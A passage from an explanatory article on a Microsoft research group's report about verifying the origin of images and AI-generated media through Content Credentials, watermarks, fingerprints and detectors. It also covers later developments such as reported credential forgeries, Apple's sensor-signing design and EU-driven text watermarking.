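The outcomes are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean that checking works a third of the time. The group expects most files to end up in the bottom row until Content Credentials are more common. The 16 outcomes with a matching manifest amount to one finding, because the other two results make no difference once the manifest matches. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes the 60 as combinations of methods that the team "tested", but they are combinations of results, which the team worked out by reasoning, without running experiments.

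The report's few laboratory figures concern AI detectors, which estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. In one experiment, training a detector on manipulated images cut an attack's success rate from 41% to 2%. The group puts the accuracy of Microsoft's own detectors at around 95% or better, but calls this speculation and limits it to known image generators and files that nobody has altered to fool the detector. It treats detectors as a last resort for content that carries no other signal, partly because people are more likely to believe a good detector's mistakes.

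### Two routes to high confidence

The group's main proposal is high-confidence validation, which means verifying with certainty, under defined conditions, claims about a file's origin and changes. For example, if a Microsoft service generates a picture of a flooded street and signs it online, a checking tool first looks for a manifest in the file. It then checks that the signature is valid and comes from a trusted signer, and finally checks the hash. If all three checks succeed, the tool can stop.

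If someone has deleted the manifest, or attached one that doesn't match, the tool uses the watermark to fetch the stored copy, as in the C2PA's guidance. It then compares the picture's hash with the one in the stored manifest, a stricter test than the guidance's comparison of fingerprints. This second route therefore helps only if the picture data are unchanged. When a social network recompresses a picture and drops its manifest, the watermark may survive, but the hash will differ and the result falls to low confidence.

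Microsoft presents the watermark as a way to validate "a broader volume" of media, but does not estimate how much broader. In principle, a tool could find these exact copies without a watermark by searching for the hash, as AMP did in 2020. The watermark is more useful for finding the history of altered copies, which the group would show to investigators but not to the public.

As with any manifest, this certainty doesn't cover whether the signer's statements are true. The group will vouch for those statements only when Microsoft is the signer and the content was both generated and signed online. It also expects attackers with a state's resources to defeat all three methods.

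### Fingerprints

A fingerprint fails the group's test because it is designed to tolerate changes to a picture. It stays the same when somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format, but it can also stay the same when a small edit changes the picture's meaning. Two unrelated pictures can share a fingerprint, and an attacker can produce such a pair on purpose. For people to compare possible matches by eye, the database must store thumbnails as well as fingerprints, which makes it more expensive.

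One part of the scoring is hard to follow. In eight of the 60 outcomes, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, yet Young and colleagues rate all eight low or lowest and call them possible matches. When a watermark leads to a matching manifest, they rate the result high. An exact hash match should be equally strong evidence however the tool found the manifest, and they attribute their full confidence to the hash and the signature. Cost is the stronger argument against using fingerprints in a public tool.

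### Cameras without a connection

A data centre's administrators have good reason to protect the signing software, but the owner of an offline device may be the attacker. On most computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it is much worse at stopping the wrong program from using the key. A conventional offline camera may therefore put a genuine signature on a false statement, and checks of the signature and hash will still succeed.

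The group's answer is a secure enclave, an isolated part of the device's hardware that the owner's other software can't alter. The enclave would hold the key, assemble the manifest and sign it. The connection from the camera's sensor to the enclave also needs protection, because the enclave will sign whatever it receives.

Young and colleagues considered the problem hardest on personal computers and "relatively tractable" on phones. Android and iOS can detect some tampering and prove to an outside service that the expected program is running. The group cited Google's Pixel phones as an example.

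The report recommends that checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results, which it says conventional offline devices can't produce. Yet it also recommends that the tools show valid manifests from offline devices, with a cue for viewers when the signer's security is low. The exception is sensible, since people recording abuses may have no safe or reliable internet connection, but it makes the design of that cue important.

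### A real photograph that looks AI-made

In a reversal attack, somebody makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Young gave Microsoft the example of a genuine photograph of a sports crowd in which 80% support the home team. The away team's supporters claim online that the crowd is fake, and somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to one person in a corner of the picture. The tool correctly records that AI edited part of the picture. If a website shortens this record to "AI", the label seems to confirm that the crowd is fake.

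Every statement in the manifest is true, so stronger cryptography wouldn't help. The group wants the website to mark the edited area and, where possible, show a thumbnail of the original, so that a viewer could see that the crowd was real and the edit trivial. Marking the area addresses the question Jenks put to Avid about which parts AI had changed. It works only if the editing program records the area and the website keeps the record, so the group also asks social networks to let users download the full manifest.

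Current displays are far from this. Young and colleagues shared one AI-generated picture on five platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed its Content Credential automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label in their examples appeared after the user opted into it. One picture is a small sample, but the differences support the group's request that the C2PA promote common display standards based on user research.

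The group left detailed user studies to later work, and those studies could still show that viewers ignore or misunderstand the marked area. Microsoft has taken up the question in Project Provenance.

The law may also push platforms towards worse displays. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to disclose certain provenance data, according to Young and colleagues. They worry that the wording covers older, unsigned metadata, such as the date and time a camera writes into a photograph. Anyone can edit this metadata, so a platform could present an old disaster as today's news. The group also considers it technically impossible to make labels "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which California requires only as far as is feasible.

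Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley who was not involved in the study, thought wide adoption of its framework would make deceiving the public "significantly harder", though skilled attackers could still get round it. The Decoder took his assessment from MIT Technology Review, which also asked Horvitz whether Microsoft would follow the recommendations on its own platforms. Horvitz made no commitment, but Microsoft said in a statement that its product groups had taken part in the study and would act on its findings.

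### The Conformance Program

A checking tool has to decide which signers to accept and how far to rely on their devices. The C2PA launched its Conformance Program in 2025 to help with both decisions. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, it covers products that create or check Content Credentials and the authorities that issue signing certificates. An applicant signs a legal agreement, describes how its product generates and protects keys, and answers questions from program staff. Successful products go on a public list.

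The programme has two assurance levels, and the higher one relies on security hardware. The level indicates how much confidence there is that a product signs only what its makers intended. The certificate authority writes the level into the signing certificate, so a checking tool can read it along with the signature. Each product has a maximum level, but an individual copy may receive a certificate at a lower level.

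The C2PA also replaced its interim list of trusted certificates with an official one and froze the old list on 1 January 2026. Content signed under the old list while its certificate was valid still counts as valid under the older rules, and the C2PA encourages tools that check content to show viewers which rules applied.

A level's value depends on who verifies it. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), an account of a talk that May, reports that applicants declared their own compliance in the first phase because audits were complex and the C2PA wanted to start quickly. Young and colleagues noted a second gap, the lack of guidance on how to show the levels to viewers.

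Google's Pixel Camera app had reached the higher level by September 2025, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* called the Pixel 10 the first device to reach it.

### Later tests of the hardware argument

In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that people can forge credentials from Android camera apps. Neither Google nor the C2PA appears to have replied publicly. Buchanan writes that the relevant parties had known about the weaknesses for at least 90 days, and that Google seems to have removed the label "captured with a camera" from his demonstration video on YouTube.

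The finding supports the group's warning about devices in their owners' hands but counts against the group's optimism about phones. It also shows that the programme's highest level does not guarantee that a picture came from a camera. Young and colleagues recommend updating the lists of trusted signers after incidents, but that is hard here because a tool that stopped trusting the affected phones would also reject genuine photographs taken with them.

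In October, Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, presented a picture that still passed every checking tool he could find, even though he had altered it after signing. The direct route to high confidence relies on the hash check to catch any such change, so its certainty depends on both sound cryptography and stricter rules for the tools.

By 2 September, a week after the August finding, Google had further extended Content Credentials to Google Messages, which could display them for photos, videos and audio on Android, according to Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. Showing a file's history inside a messaging app is close to what the Microsoft group wanted, but it also exposes more people to any forged history.

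Apple announced a different design that month. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works on the iPhone 18 Pro. Each camera sensor creates its own key in the factory and signs the raw picture before it leaves the sensor. The phone's security chip separately signs details such as zoom and exposure. If the user later wants a Reference Image, Apple's servers check that the sensor and phone belong together, process the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it.

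This goes further than an enclave that signs what other software passes to it. It also lets people take the picture offline and leaves the final check to a data centre. Apple can revoke every image from a sensor whose output stops looking physically plausible. But even a perfectly secure sensor can photograph a screen showing a fake, and Gregory found nothing in Apple's technical paper on whether its fraud checks cover this. He drew on that paper and a company briefing, so his article is good evidence of the design but not of how well it resists attack.

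### Marking AI-generated text

Young and colleagues left text out of their analysis because the methods for it were less mature. Signed manifests worked only in formats with room for metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. All text watermarks were vulnerable to paraphrasing and were hard to detect in short passages.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification has since eased the first limit by extending manifests to plain text documents, as C2PA (2026) announced that February. By the end of November, Microsoft (2026) was documenting three ways of marking AI-generated text in Microsoft 365:

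| Marker | Where it applies | What editing does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, created and no user has changed | The manifest may be lost |
| Office provenance marker | Office files that somebody created or edited with AI features | It stays through editing and co-authoring in Microsoft 365 |
| Text watermark | Text from an AI model, including chat replies | It travels with the text, but rewriting can remove it |

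Only the first could pass the group's test for high confidence, and only until somebody edits the document. The Office marker survives editing, but it can't show which passages AI wrote. It is an identifier stored in the file, and Microsoft mentions no signature protecting it. Detecting the watermark requires the model provider's software, and the group had concluded that a watermark without a matching manifest can't give high confidence.

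So the paraphrasing problem that led the group to set text aside remains. Regulation probably explains the change better than technical progress, because Microsoft connects the markers with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. According to Masnick, EU rules also forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to watermark its text.
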